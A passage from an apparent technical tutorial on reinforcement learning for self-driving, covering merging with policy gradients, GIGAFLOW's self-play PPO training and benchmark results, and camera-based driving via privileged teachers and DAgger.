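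After each drive, the learner adds up the rewards and makes all the actions of a good drive more likely. It needs no model of the other drivers, because the terms that describe their reactions drop out of the gradient. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) point out in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that the derivation does not require the state to be complete.

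Subtracting a baseline from the returns makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Suppose a policy with a single weight $\theta$ goes with a probability of 30% and waits otherwise, and that this probability is a logistic (S-shaped) function of $\theta$. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.7 for going and −0.3 for waiting. If going returns 0.5 and waiting 0.2, one drive gives an estimate of either $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$ or $0.2 \times (-0.3) = -0.06$, with an average of 0.063. Subtracting the average return, 0.29, from both returns changes the two estimates to 0.147 and 0.027. Their average is still 0.063, but they are much closer together, so the learner needs fewer drives to find which way to adjust $\theta$.

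### The double merge

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who lead the driver-assistance company Mobileye, worked with Shammah to apply the estimator to a *double merge*, where two roads join for about 100 m and then split. Many of the cars on each side need to cross to the other, and a car that fails to cross in time leaves on the wrong road.

Their system splits the driver in two. A learned policy picks what the researchers call desires:

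- a target speed
- a sideways position, which can be the centre of a lane or the line between two lanes
- a label for every other car: give way to it, take way from it, or keep an offset from it.

A non-learned planner then searches for the best path over the next second, represented as ten points 0.1 seconds apart. Each desire adds a cost to the path. If another car is labelled "give way", the agent should arrive at least 0.5 seconds after that car at the point where their paths meet. If the agent would arrive after 0.6 seconds and the other car after 0.8, the cost is $0.8 - 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.7$. For "take way", the same path has a cost of 0.3, because the agent arrives only 0.2 seconds before the other car instead of the required 0.5.

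Whatever the desires are, the path may not leave the road or come close to where another car is predicted to be at about that time. The researchers kept safety out of the reward and enforced it through these hard constraints because a penalty large enough to make accidents very rare would make the gradient estimates far too noisy.

With five other cars, each given one of three labels, and seven sideways positions, the labels and positions alone give $7 \times 3^5 = 1{,}701$ combinations. To avoid choosing among them all at once, the policy follows a graph of smaller decisions. It decides whether the car is preparing to merge or already merging, then whether to change lane. If so, it chooses to go, to push in by driving on the lane marking, or to stay for now. It then chooses whether to speed up, slow down or hold its speed, and labels the other cars one by one.

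The graph also shortens the time between a decision and its result. A full double merge takes about 250 decisions at ten a second, and the noise in the estimator grows with the number of decisions. But once the car has committed to changing lane, the labels can be judged on the next two or three seconds, or 20 to 30 decisions.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate human drivers, then improved it in a simulator. They split the simulated cars into two groups, trained one against the other until it stopped improving, then swapped their roles, and repeated this for ten rounds. They show the result in videos made with proprietary software and give no success or collision rates. The hard constraints also depend on accurate predictions, because the planner avoids only one predicted path per car, whereas the method of Krasowski and colleagues avoids every path the car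 could take. Avoiding only one path leaves the double-merge car more room to negotiate, but a driver who departs from the prediction can still cause a crash.

### Practising against earlier copies

In *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, Tang (2020) measured the effect of this kind of training. Working at Apple, Tang simulated a similar double merge (also called a zipper merge) on a road layout traced from a satellite image, with up to ten other cars. The agent received a top-down picture of the scene and 76 numbers about its route and the eight nearest cars, and controlled steering, acceleration and turn signals. Its reward was +100 for reaching its destination, −500 for a collision and −250 for leaving the road, with smaller terms for speed and smoothness. Tang trained it for about ten million steps, or 278 hours of driving, with PPO, a policy-gradient method that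 limits how much each update can change the policy.

Training had three stages. The agent first practised among scripted IDM cars that could also change lanes. In the second stage, 30% of the cars were scripted, 30% used the policy from the first stage, and 40% used the policy in training. The last stage added the agents from the second. Tang then tested each policy in 250 merges per type of traffic:

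| Driver | Success among scripted cars | Success when half the cars are first-stage agents | Success in the final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 62.8% | – | – |
| After stage 1 | 94.8% | 77.2% | – |
| After stage 2 | 96.0% | 91.2% | – |
| After stage 3 | 93.2% | 94.8% | 98.2% |

Tang's headline result is an improvement from 63% to 98%, but the two figures were measured in different traffic. In the final mixture, 40% of the cars were agents from the last stage, which were familiar to the final policy. Among scripted cars, the three learned policies performed about equally well, given a margin of at least a percentage point on each score. Self-play mainly made the policy less brittle. When half the scripted cars were replaced with copies of the first-stage agent, that agent's collision rate rose from 4.0% to 12.4%, while the final agent's rate in the same traffic was 4.8%.

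The agents learned to signal and wait for a gap, to overtake a car that was blocking a gap, and to brake for an aggressive driver. The remaining collisions most often happened because the car in front stopped suddenly.

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, trained a similar series of agents using level-k reasoning, a game theory idea in which each player assumes that the others think less far ahead. Each new agent trains among drivers from any of the lower levels. Standard reinforcement learning failed to learn a good strategy when gaps were about 2 m. In later self-play experiments, agents improve continuously instead of in separate levels, over more than a billion kilometres of driving.

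### What a good score shows

Tang attributes the first-stage agent's failure to the cars it trained against. If scripted cars always yield, the agent learns to force its way in, which is reasonable in that simulator but dangerous anywhere else.

The standard IDM formula also has no reaction time. Suppose a car on the main road is doing 10 m/s when another car merges 6 m ahead of it at 5 m/s. An IDM car brakes at once, and with a deceleration of 8 m/s² it matches the merging car's speed after closing 1.6 m of the gap, so the simulator would score the merge as a success. A person who takes a second to react closes 5 m of the gap before braking, and the remaining 1 m is too short to avoid hitting the merging car.

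A high score among scripted cars therefore shows that the agent has learned to handle that script. It is good evidence that the method can learn timing and gap selection, but weak evidence of how the policy would perform among human drivers. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, conclude that rule-based models such as IDM capture overall patterns of traffic but struggle to reproduce how much individual drivers vary and adapt. Cars replayed from recorded traffic move like human drivers but cannot respond to the agent. Testing a policy among drivers that were not in its training, as Tang did with the first-stage agent, takes little extra work and exposes much of the problem.

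Recent work still relies heavily on simple simulators. Contreras, Poh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network*, trained PPO agents for one to three million steps in one such simulator, highway-env. Their network uses attention, which learns how much weight to give each surrounding car. On the highway, it averaged 29.3 m/s and none of its 500 test drives ended early, while 9% and 18% of drives ended early for two networks without attention.

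At the intersection, where the agent had to turn left across traffic, the same network was the fastest of the four at 8.2 m/s, but 43% of its drives ended early. An older attention network earned the highest reward, averaging 6.9 m/s with 27% of its drives ending early.

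## What happens when agents practise against copies of themselves for a billion kilometres?

Tang's merging agents practised among frozen copies of earlier agents for 278 hours. In full *self-play*, the learning policy also controls the other road users, so the traffic improves along with the policy and needs no scripting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used self-play on a far larger scale than earlier driving experiments, training their GIGAFLOW policy with PPO over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. It then beat the best specialised driving policies on three benchmarks without training on any of them.

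### The PPO algorithm

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, builds on the score-function estimator used for the double merge. That estimator makes every action in a good drive more likely. In a two-minute drive with a decision every 0.3 seconds, all 400 actions get the same credit, even if the drive went well because of a single well-timed stop.

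PPO replaces the return with the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the policy drives. A critic network estimates it, and each new transition shows how far off the critic was:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic estimates the value of a state at 5.0. The car pulls out, collects no reward in the next 0.3 seconds, and reaches a state with an estimated value of 4.2, because a van is now close behind. With $\gamma = 0.999$, $\delta$ is about −0.8, so pulling out went worse than expected.

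One such error is only as reliable as the critic's two estimates, and it misses anything that happens later. *Generalised advantage estimation* therefore adds up the errors that follow, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, only the first error counts. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later estimates cancel out, leaving the rewards the car collected minus $V(s_t)$. This is right on average but includes all the random variation of the drive. GIGAFLOW uses 0.95, so the weight of an error halves every 13 decisions, or four seconds. Its discount factor of 0.999 gives a reward five minutes away 37% of its full weight, whereas the horizon for Wayve's car was about two seconds. When the team blocked a road 156 m in front of a GIGAFLOW car, the car took another route.

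The plain estimator is valid only for the policy that collected the data, so each batch would allow one small update. PPO makes several updates per batch by reweighting each action with the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Maximising the average of $\rho_t \hat A_t$ starts out identical to the plain estimator, because the gradient of $\rho_t$ equals the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ while the two policies are the same. Later updates can go badly wrong. The learner can keep raising the probability of an action whose advantage was positive by luck, until the policy drives in ways the batch has no information about. PPO removes the incentive to move that far:

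$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and GIGAFLOW sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. Suppose the old policy pulled out 30% of the time and the advantage was +0.5. Raising the probability to 36% lifts the objective from 0.5 to 0.6, and raising it further gains nothing. If the advantage was −0.5, lowering the probability below 24% gains nothing. But suppose, with the same negative advantage, updates for other situations have pushed the probability up to 45%. The ratio is then 1.5, and the objective uses the unclipped value of −0.75 because it is lower than the clipped −0.6, so the gradient still pulls the probability back down.

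PPO discards each batch after a few passes (three in GIGAFLOW). That would be wasteful on a real car, but it matters little when a simulator produces a million transitions a second. Self-play also makes old data less useful, since a stored transition records how an earlier version of the traffic reacted. In GIGAFLOW about 2.6 million agents act at once, and each makes 128 decisions before the next round of training, so one batch holds roughly 330 million transitions. A full run of a trillion transitions has only about 3,000 batches. Averaging over so many drives removes most of the noise that slows policy-gradient learning on small batches.

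### One policy for every road user

GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight GPUs, each world with 1 to 150 agents. The roads come from eight CARLA maps totalling 136 km, which the simulator stretches, slants and mirrors into 128 variants. Each agent starts at a random place and has to reach a random point on the map, sometimes via up to three waypoints.

A single policy controls all the agents, which can be the size of a pedestrian, a car or a truck. The simulator draws each agent's length between 0.8 and 7 m and its width between 0.8 and 3 m. Each agent receives its own dimensions as inputs and adjusts its driving to them. In one test, a compact vehicle made a U-turn where a larger one needed a three-point turn.

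The policy also observes its speed and position in the lane, the nearest road edges and lane points, the distance from those points to its goal, and up to 20 nearby agents. It gets each agent's position, heading, speed and size, but not its acceleration or destination. It chooses among 12 actions, each combining one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three changes in sideways acceleration. These changes add up from one decision to the next, as the Stanford car's changes to its wheel angle did.

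The actor and critic have three million weights each, which is small by current standards. Sharing one network among all agents also reduces computation, because the GPUs can compute every agent's action in one pass.

### Random reward weights

If every agent wanted the same things, the policy could settle on conventions that work only among copies. GIGAFLOW therefore draws a new set of reward weights for each agent at the start of each episode:

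| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal or a waypoint | +1 |
| Collision | minus a random weight from 0 to 3, and minus 0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Leaving the road | minus a random weight from 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | minus a random weight from 0 to 1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit | minus a random weight from 0 to 0.1 |

Smaller reward terms cover lane-keeping, reversing and progress. An agent that drew a collision weight of 0 loses 1 point for hitting something at 10 m/s, the same amount it earns for reaching a goal. An agent that drew 3 loses 4 points, so it has more reason to slow down.

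Each agent receives its own reward weights as inputs, because the best action in a given situation depends on them. Without these inputs, the network could only learn a compromise. It instead learns a range of driving styles, and an engineer can choose a cautious one after training by setting the inputs. Agents do not receive each other's weights, so the policy has to drive without information about whether a nearby car is careful or reckless.

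The team added some faulty drivers. Up to 5% of agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. The learner does not train on these agents' driving, but the other agents have to cope with it.

Discounting gave some agents a reason to run red lights. If a goal lies just past the light, waiting a minute reduces its value by 18%, so any agent with a red-light penalty weight below 0.18 gets more reward by running the light. A ten-second wait reduces the value by only 3%. The team therefore capped red lights at ten seconds in training, but the policy still waited at much longer ones in the benchmarks.

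As crashes became rare, simulator bugs caused most of the remaining ones. Some map files had gaps of under a millimetre between neighbouring lanes, and the simulator counted a car crossing one as off the road. The team found these bugs by watching videos of the failures, and each round of fixes also improved the benchmark scores.

### Discarding uneventful driving

Most driving is uneventful, and a trained critic predicts its outcome well, so the advantages are close to zero. The gradient weights each action by its advantage, so these transitions barely change the policy, but they still take time to process. Together, the eight GPUs make eight updates a second, each on 256,000 transitions, or about two million transitions a second. With three passes over every batch, training can use at most 680,000 new transitions a second, while the policy can make 7.4 million decisions a second when it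 drives without training.

*Advantage filtering* removes any transition whose advantage is smaller than 1% of a running average of the largest. If that average is 3, the cut-off is 0.03. The filter discards about 80% of transitions, and more than 90% early in training. It raises the overall speed from 530,000 to 1.2 million steps a second. (The lower figure is the one that Wu and colleagues list for GIGAFLOW in their comparison of simulators.)

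In test runs with about 30% of the full computing budget, the policy trained without filtering levelled off at a lower score on one set of CARLA routes and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had expected filtering only to save time. They suggest it would also help in other settings where gathering data takes less computation than calculating gradients.

A full run takes just under ten days and costs roughly $8,000 in rented computing, based on the team's estimate of about $5 per million km.

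### When merging appears

To track the policy's progress, the team built a test in which an accident blocks all but one lane of a highway, forcing every car into the one left open. They ran it 100 times at each of several stages of training. The figures in the third column are estimates based on the average training speed.

| Transitions | Driving time | Time on the machine | Behaviour at the bottleneck |
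|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 1 year | 1.4 minutes | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 10⁹ | 9.5 years | 14 minutes | Cars avoid collisions and sometimes change lanes, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 × 10⁹ | 48 years | 1.2 hours | Cars merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10¹⁰ | 95 years | 2.3 hours | Cars in the leftmost lane sometimes get through |
| 10¹¹ | 950 years | 23 hours | All cars get through without incident |

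In a harder test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge into one without traffic lights. The policy learned the right turn first, then unprotected left turns and U-turns, and became reliable only after the full trillion transitions.

These figures overstate how much experience an agent needs to learn to merge, because the policy was learning everything else about driving at the same time. Tang's agent reached 98% success on one simulated merge after ten million transitions. At the bottleneck, copies of one policy controlled every car, so the test measures how well they coordinate with each other, not how well they handle a human driver who refuses to leave a gap.

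### Scores on three benchmarks

CARLA's benchmark routes are 1 to 3 km long and include staged hazards, such as a pedestrian running into the road. The nuPlan benchmark starts from recorded scenes in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In the version used here, the other vehicles follow their lanes under the IDM car-following formula, while pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 100 and combines at-fault collisions, progress, comfort, speeding and several other measures. Waymax, a simulator for recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, is similar, except that its cars follow the paths real drivers took.

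| Benchmark | Length of a test | GIGAFLOW | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Several minutes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, Val14 split (1,118 scenes) | Up to 14 seconds | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax (44,097 scenes) | 8 seconds | 99.16 | 94.3 |

GIGAFLOW beat the previous best driver on CARLA, a hand-written one, most clearly on the Longest6 routes, where it scored 92 to the older driver's 83. Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made one by multiplying the distance covered relative to the recorded human by the share of scenes in which the car neither collided nor left the road.

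A single policy did all this *zero-shot*, meaning without training on the benchmarks' scenes. The benchmarks score driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan does not penalise running red lights but does penalise hard braking. Zero-shot is a little generous for CARLA, since the training maps were variants of CARLA's own, but the nuPlan and Waymo roads were new to the policy.

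### Who caused the remaining failures?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision in nuPlan and Waymax, and put nearly all of them down to the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Collisions | Causes, according to the team |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 15 in 1,118 scenes | 9 from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, 4 from pedestrians who walked into the car, 2 from other vehicles that broke traffic-light rules |
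| Waymax | 187 in 44,097 scenes | 104 from unavoidable behaviour by the IDM cars, 78 from scenes that began with a collision, 5 avoidable and the policy's fault |

In CARLA, 33% of all infractions were attributed to gridlock among the simulator's own cars, 20% to pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road and never react, and 16% to imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights. The remaining 31% fell outside these categories.

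The faulty starts are hard to dispute, because the collision had already happened when the scenario began. The darting pedestrians are more debatable. The team argues that a policy could avoid them only by drastically overfitting to the scenario, but a careful human slows down beside a crowded pavement, and some real pedestrians do run out. The team judged its own policy, but it published videos of all the infractions for others to check.

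Collisions explain only a small part of the 6.2 points the policy lost on nuPlan. Even if each of the 15 collisions had reduced its scene's score to zero, they would account for 1.3 points. The policy lost more on progress, on leaving enough time to avoid a collision, and on comfort.

Scores this high are weak evidence that a policy drives better than a person. In the nuPlan results that Wu and colleagues report, a replay of the human driver's recorded path scores only 82. The replayed car cannot respond when the simulated traffic moves differently from the real traffic, so it drives into other vehicles. In Waymax, replayed human driving scores at most 99.07, so GIGAFLOW's 99.16 mainly shows that the test leaves little room for improvement.

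The tests are also short. Each Waymax scene covers less than 100 m, so all 44,097 add up to less than 4,410 km. Human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco average one crash per 24,800 km, and American drivers overall average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. A policy could therefore finish the whole benchmark without an avoidable collision and still crash far more often than people.

To measure rarer failures, the team let 50 cautious copies of the policy drive together for long periods. The cars averaged 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. That is 3.6 times the American average, but every car in the test was one of these cautious copies. The team had also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement, raised the decision rate to 15 a second, and made each car appear 10 cm larger on each side to the others.

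### Planning without perception

Like other object-level policies, GIGAFLOW drives from a list of nearby road users and a map. CARLA's public leaderboard doesn't supply this information, so the team changed the test code to provide it, as the hand-written driver's developers had done. The two scores can therefore be compared fairly with each other, but not with those of camera-based systems.

The information in nuPlan and Waymax is imperfect because software extracted the positions from real sensor recordings, in which a car is sometimes hidden until the last moment or a traffic light has the wrong state. GIGAFLOW handled these errors even though its training included only simple noise, which is the best evidence that its driving doesn't depend on perfect inputs. Driving on a real road is harder, though, because the car must produce this information in a fraction of a second, while labelling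 software can take longer and use later frames of the recording.

Zero-shot success shows that the decision-making carries over to new roads and to traffic with different rules. But Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that nobody can make claims about self-play in the physical world before testing ways to transfer these policies.

### Faster simulators and richer scenes

Other object-level simulators for self-play came before and after GIGAFLOW. GPUDrive (2024) uses a game engine to simulate recorded Waymo scenes on the GPU. Its developers reported about a million steps a second when running many scenes at once, but Wu and colleagues measured 22,000 on a server GPU in what they consider a realistic configuration. PufferDrive, written in C, reached 745,000 in the same comparison. Both GPUDrive and PufferDrive simulate only vehicles and have no traffic lights.

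CaRL, another PPO policy, uses a simpler reward without a long list of terms to balance. It mainly rewards progress along the route, and violations either reduce that reward or end the drive. CaRL scored 90.6 on nuPlan, 3.2 points below GIGAFLOW.

Wu and colleagues changed the training scenes instead in TerraZero. GIGAFLOW relies on random starting positions and driving styles to produce difficult situations, and its only fixed obstacles are immobile vehicles. TerraZero takes road maps from recordings, but not the recorded drivers, and adds generated hazards such as cones that close a lane, crashed cars, parked buses, jaywalkers and scripted drivers who may switch between cautious and assertive driving. The scripted road users also address a weakness of self-play by preventing copies of one policy from settling into symmetrical habits that no outsider shares.

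TerraZero's policy has about 3.5 million weights and was trained on 16 GPUs. The simulator hides the goal from 30% of vehicles so that the policy learns to follow the road sensibly without one. GIGAFLOW discards low-advantage transitions, while TerraZero samples stretches of driving in proportion to their advantages and then corrects for the resulting bias.

| Driver on nuPlan Val14 | Method | Score | Avoiding at-fault collisions |
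|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Hand-written rules | 77.3 | 89.2 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation learning | 85.4 | – |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 97.1 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.1 | 97.9 |
| GIGAFLOW | Reinforcement learning, self-play | 93.8 | 98.4 |
| TerraZero | Reinforcement learning, self-play | 94.2 | 99.0 |

The gap between the best imitation policy and the two self-play policies is large, but GIGAFLOW and TerraZero are too close to show which recipe is better, especially as TerraZero trained on nuPlan's maps and GIGAFLOW did not. Wu and colleagues also set the policy's reward-weight inputs for each benchmark, without retraining it.

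Their most distinctive result is that TerraZero's policy also came top on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds construction zones, accident sites and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes. Wu and colleagues know of no other fully learned policy that leads both benchmarks. The policy had trained on randomly generated versions of the same categories of hazard, so InterPlan tests whether it can handle new examples of hazards its designers anticipated. The result is weaker evidence of how it would handle hazards that nobody thought of.

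In late 2026, a group from the car-parts supplier Valeo, the German research organisation KE:SAI and New York University released the first open-source equivalent of Apple's and TerraZero's policies. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, describes a simulator, training code and trained policies that build on GPUDrive and PufferDrive. The group trained the policies on CARLA maps alone and reports that they match the benchmark performance of GIGAFLOW and TerraZero.

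OpenGigaflow runs Apple's GIGAFLOW training recipe on one GPU, where Apple used eight. Part of the gain comes from newer hardware, since Apple's team used the older A100. On eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, OpenGigaflow runs 10.5 million steps a second, compared with 2.8 million for TerraZero on eight server GPUs. If OpenGigaflow sustains that speed during training, a trillion transitions would take about 26 hours.

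All these policies still need a list of positions as input. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) trained a similar policy with PPO, then used it to teach a planner that uses only camera images.

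## Can an agent learn to drive from camera images?

Yes, and in 2026 one group trained such an agent by reinforcement learning alone. Most of the strongest camera-based agents are instead trained in two stages. One policy learns to drive from exact positions, and then a second policy, which has only cameras, learns to copy it.

A camera image can contain a few hundred thousand numbers and, as with the slot car, the reward doesn't show which of them matter. A policy that runs a red light gets one penalty, and it needs many such penalties to learn that a few red pixels came before each one. A small image can lose those pixels. In an image 84 pixels wide, the size that DeepMind's Atari agents used, a 30 cm lamp 30 m away is less than half a pixel wide if the camera has a 90-degree field of view. A bigger image needs a bigger network, so the same weak reward signal has to train more weights.

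Images also slow down every step, because photorealistic simulators run thousands of times slower than object-level ones and the network has to process each picture. A camera cannot show a car hidden behind a van, and a single image does not show how fast anything is moving.

### A rally game and a simulated town

Following a lane, as Wayve's car did, is relatively easy because the road fills much of the picture. In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) tried the harder task of driving in the rally game WRC 6, which has snow, hairpin bends and slippery roads. They used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which several copies of the driver practise at once and send their updates to one shared network. The copies are on different stretches of road, so their experience is varied enough without a replay buffer.

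The driver received an 84 by 84 pixel colour image and the car's speed. It chose among 32 combinations of steering, accelerator, brake and handbrake. The reward at each step was

$$r = v\,(\cos\alpha - d)$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\alpha$ the angle between the car and the road, and $d$ the distance from the middle of the road. Without $d$, the car could slide along the guard rail at no cost, since the rail runs parallel to the road. After a crash, the car restarted at a random checkpoint. Restarting at the beginning of the track gave better results on the training tracks and worse ones on new tracks.

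Training took 140 million steps on 29.6 km of road. The game runs at 30 frames a second, so that is about 54 days of driving if each frame is one step. The agent averaged 73 km/h and learned to drift, but it hit something 5.4 times per kilometre. It also stayed in the middle of the road where a racing driver would cut the corner.

Driving in a town requires much more than finding the edges of the road. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built the CARLA simulator on a commercial game engine, with two towns, 50 pedestrian models and 18 combinations of weather and light. CARLA can also supply the correct depth and category of every pixel, and later researchers used this data heavily.

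The study compared a modular pipeline with the imitation policy and the A3C policy. The pipeline used neural networks to label the road and hazards, hand-written rules to pick a path, and a conventional controller to follow it. A route planner told all three where to turn. A trial succeeded if the car reached its destination within the time the trip would take at 10 km/h. Collisions did not end a trial, and the cars could ignore traffic lights.

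| Task | Pipeline, training town | Imitation, training town | A3C, training town | Pipeline, new town | Imitation, new town | A3C, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 98% | 95% | 89% | 92% | 97% | 74% |
| One turn | 82% | 89% | 34% | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Any route, no traffic | 80% | 86% | 14% | 24% | 40% | 3% |
| Any route, with traffic | 77% | 83% | 7% | 24% | 38% | 2% |

On the hardest task in the training town, the A3C car strayed into the opposite lane every 180 m, while the imitation car did so every 33 km. But the A3C car hit pedestrians less often than the imitation car in all test conditions, possibly because of the large penalty for hitting them.

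The algorithm was sound, since the same agent scored 65 out of 100 in a simulated maze after 10 million steps, while an earlier version had scored 60 after 50 million. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that A3C needed more tuning than a slow simulator allows, and that 10 million steps (12 days of driving) is little for this kind of learning. The rally-driving agent had 4.5 times as much driving time and no junctions to learn.

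### Labelling the scene first

One remedy is to train the network to interpret images before it learns to drive. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde did this in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*. They first used the simulator's labels to train an image encoder to predict the category of every pixel, the presence, colour and distance of a traffic light, whether the car was at a junction, and the car's position and angle in the lane. They then froze the encoder and used reinforcement learning to train only the final layers. These layers received the encoder's internal features instead of its explicit predictions, hence the term "implicit affordances".

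They rejected the autoencoder that Wayve had used because its encoding could easily leave out a traffic light. Freezing the encoder also solved a storage problem. A replay buffer of a million small grey Atari images takes about 6 GB, but a million colour images of 288 by 288 pixels, the smallest size at which the network could reliably read traffic lights, would take about 210 GB. Storing the encoder's features instead of the images cut the memory about twentyfold.

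CARLA's built-in autopilot collected the training images for the first encoders. It always drove in the middle of the lane, so the encoders gave poor features as soon as the learning agent drifted away from it. Toromanoff and colleagues fixed this by moving the camera around the autopilot's car while recording.

The driving part of the system, based on DQN, learned from 20 million frames, or about 23 days of driving at ten frames a second. The system used a single front camera and won the camera-only track of the CARLA Challenge, an open competition on unseen maps with traffic lights and pedestrians.

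The reward made the task easier than it looks. It was highest when the car drove at a "desired speed". The team computed this speed from the exact simulator state, and it fell to zero as the car approached a red light or an obstacle. The agent still had to learn to interpret the camera images, but the reward already contained most of the rules for when to slow down.

### A teacher with exact positions

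The other remedy completely separates learning to drive from learning to see. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) first trained a *privileged teacher*, a policy that observes the exact simulator state, which they called Roach (short for "RL coach"). They then trained a student policy to copy the teacher from camera images.

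Roach, the teacher, trains on a map-like overhead image drawn from the simulator's data. The image shows the road, the planned route, lane lines, traffic lights, and the recent positions of vehicles and pedestrians. Nothing in it is hidden from view, and it leaves out weather and shadows.

With standard PPO, the car learned to stand still, like the merging car that stayed on its ramp. The team therefore added a training term that applied after each failure. If the car had crashed or run a red light, the term pushed its last 100 decisions (ten seconds) towards braking, and if it had got stuck, towards accelerating. The team also changed the shape of the policy's action distribution, which helped just as much.

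Roach trained for 10 million steps at 10 steps per second, which is 12 days of driving, the same as the A3C agent of 2017. In dense traffic in a new town with new weather, it had a driving score of 90 out of 100, compared with 70 for the autopilot. Its algorithm and reward also differed from A3C's, but the result suggests that difficulty with perception was a large part of the reason for A3C's failure.

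**Collecting the lessons.** To avoid compounding errors, the team used DAgger (dataset aggregation), with the teacher as the expert:

1. Let the teacher drive, and record the camera images with the teacher's actions.
2. Train the student on the recordings.
3. Let the student drive. At every step, ask the teacher what it would do in that exact state, and record its answer with the student's camera image.
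4. Add the new recordings to the old ones, retrain the student, and go back to step 3.

In symbols, the student's weights $\theta$ minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{student}}}\Big[\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o(s)),\ \pi_{\text{teacher}}(s)\big)\Big]$$

where $o(s)$ is the camera's view of state $s$, $\ell$ measures the mismatch, and $d_{\text{student}}$ is the distribution of states that the student reaches. In plain imitation, the states come from the teacher's driving.

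People are poor teachers for step 3 because it is hard to name the right steering angle for a car someone else is driving. A network can label every frame, and a simulated car's exact state is always available.

**Choosing what to copy.** A recorded action gives the student one steering angle and one acceleration. Roach can provide more:

- Its full probability distribution over actions, which shows how clear the choice was. The student minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.
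- The 256 numbers inside its network from which it computes the action. They don't depend on the weather, so matching them should help the student ignore it.
- Its estimate of the value of the state, which indicates how dangerous the situation is.

After five rounds of DAgger, Zhang and colleagues tested the students in a new town with new weather and busy traffic. A run succeeds if the car finishes the route without colliding or getting stuck. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Running a red light has a factor of 0.7, so running two reduces the score to 49% of what it would otherwise be.

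| Driver | Success | Driving score | Red lights run per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student copying the autopilot's actions | 31% | 43 | 3.33 |
| Student copying Roach's actions | 57% | 66 | 1.40 |
| Student copying Roach's action distribution | 74% | 79 | 0.68 |
| Student copying its distribution and internal features | 87% | 88 | 0.61 |
| Roach | 95% | 96 | 0.16 |
| Autopilot | 91% | 79 | 1.93 |

The first row is unfairly low because reflections in badly rendered puddles kept stopping that student. The next three rows show how much a student gains from richer supervision, although the best student also had a slightly different network. That student used one camera and beat the autopilot's driving score, but it ran red lights almost four times as often as its teacher.

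### Two tests with real scenes

CARLA's streets look like a computer game, so recent work relies on tests built from real recordings.

HUGSIM rebuilds recorded streets with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle. The car drives in closed loop, with the camera images redrawn as it moves. The scenes come from four public datasets and are grouped into four difficulty tiers, from Easy to Extreme. The main metric, the HD-Score, combines route completion, safety and comfort, and is reported here on a scale from 0 to 100.

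NAVSIM takes less compute. The policy sees real images and plans a path for the next four seconds, without replanning. The benchmark then simulates the path and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Earlier tests measured the distance from the human driver's path, which can be misleading. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example in which the human drove at 100 km/h. Staying in the lane at 70 km/h gives an average error of 18.75 m, while swerving 1.8 m off the road at 100 km/h gives 0.90 m. A simplified NAVSIM score gives the slower car 0.70 out of 1 and the swerving car 0.

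NAVSIM v2 adds images rendered from positions where the car has strayed from the recorded path, and gives more weight to positions that the policy's own plan would probably lead to. This tests recovery without full closed-loop simulation.

### Copying self-play teachers

By 2026, object-level policies such as GIGAFLOW were much better teachers than Roach. Three groups have since used object-level teachers to train camera policies, and their methods differ mainly in where the student practises.

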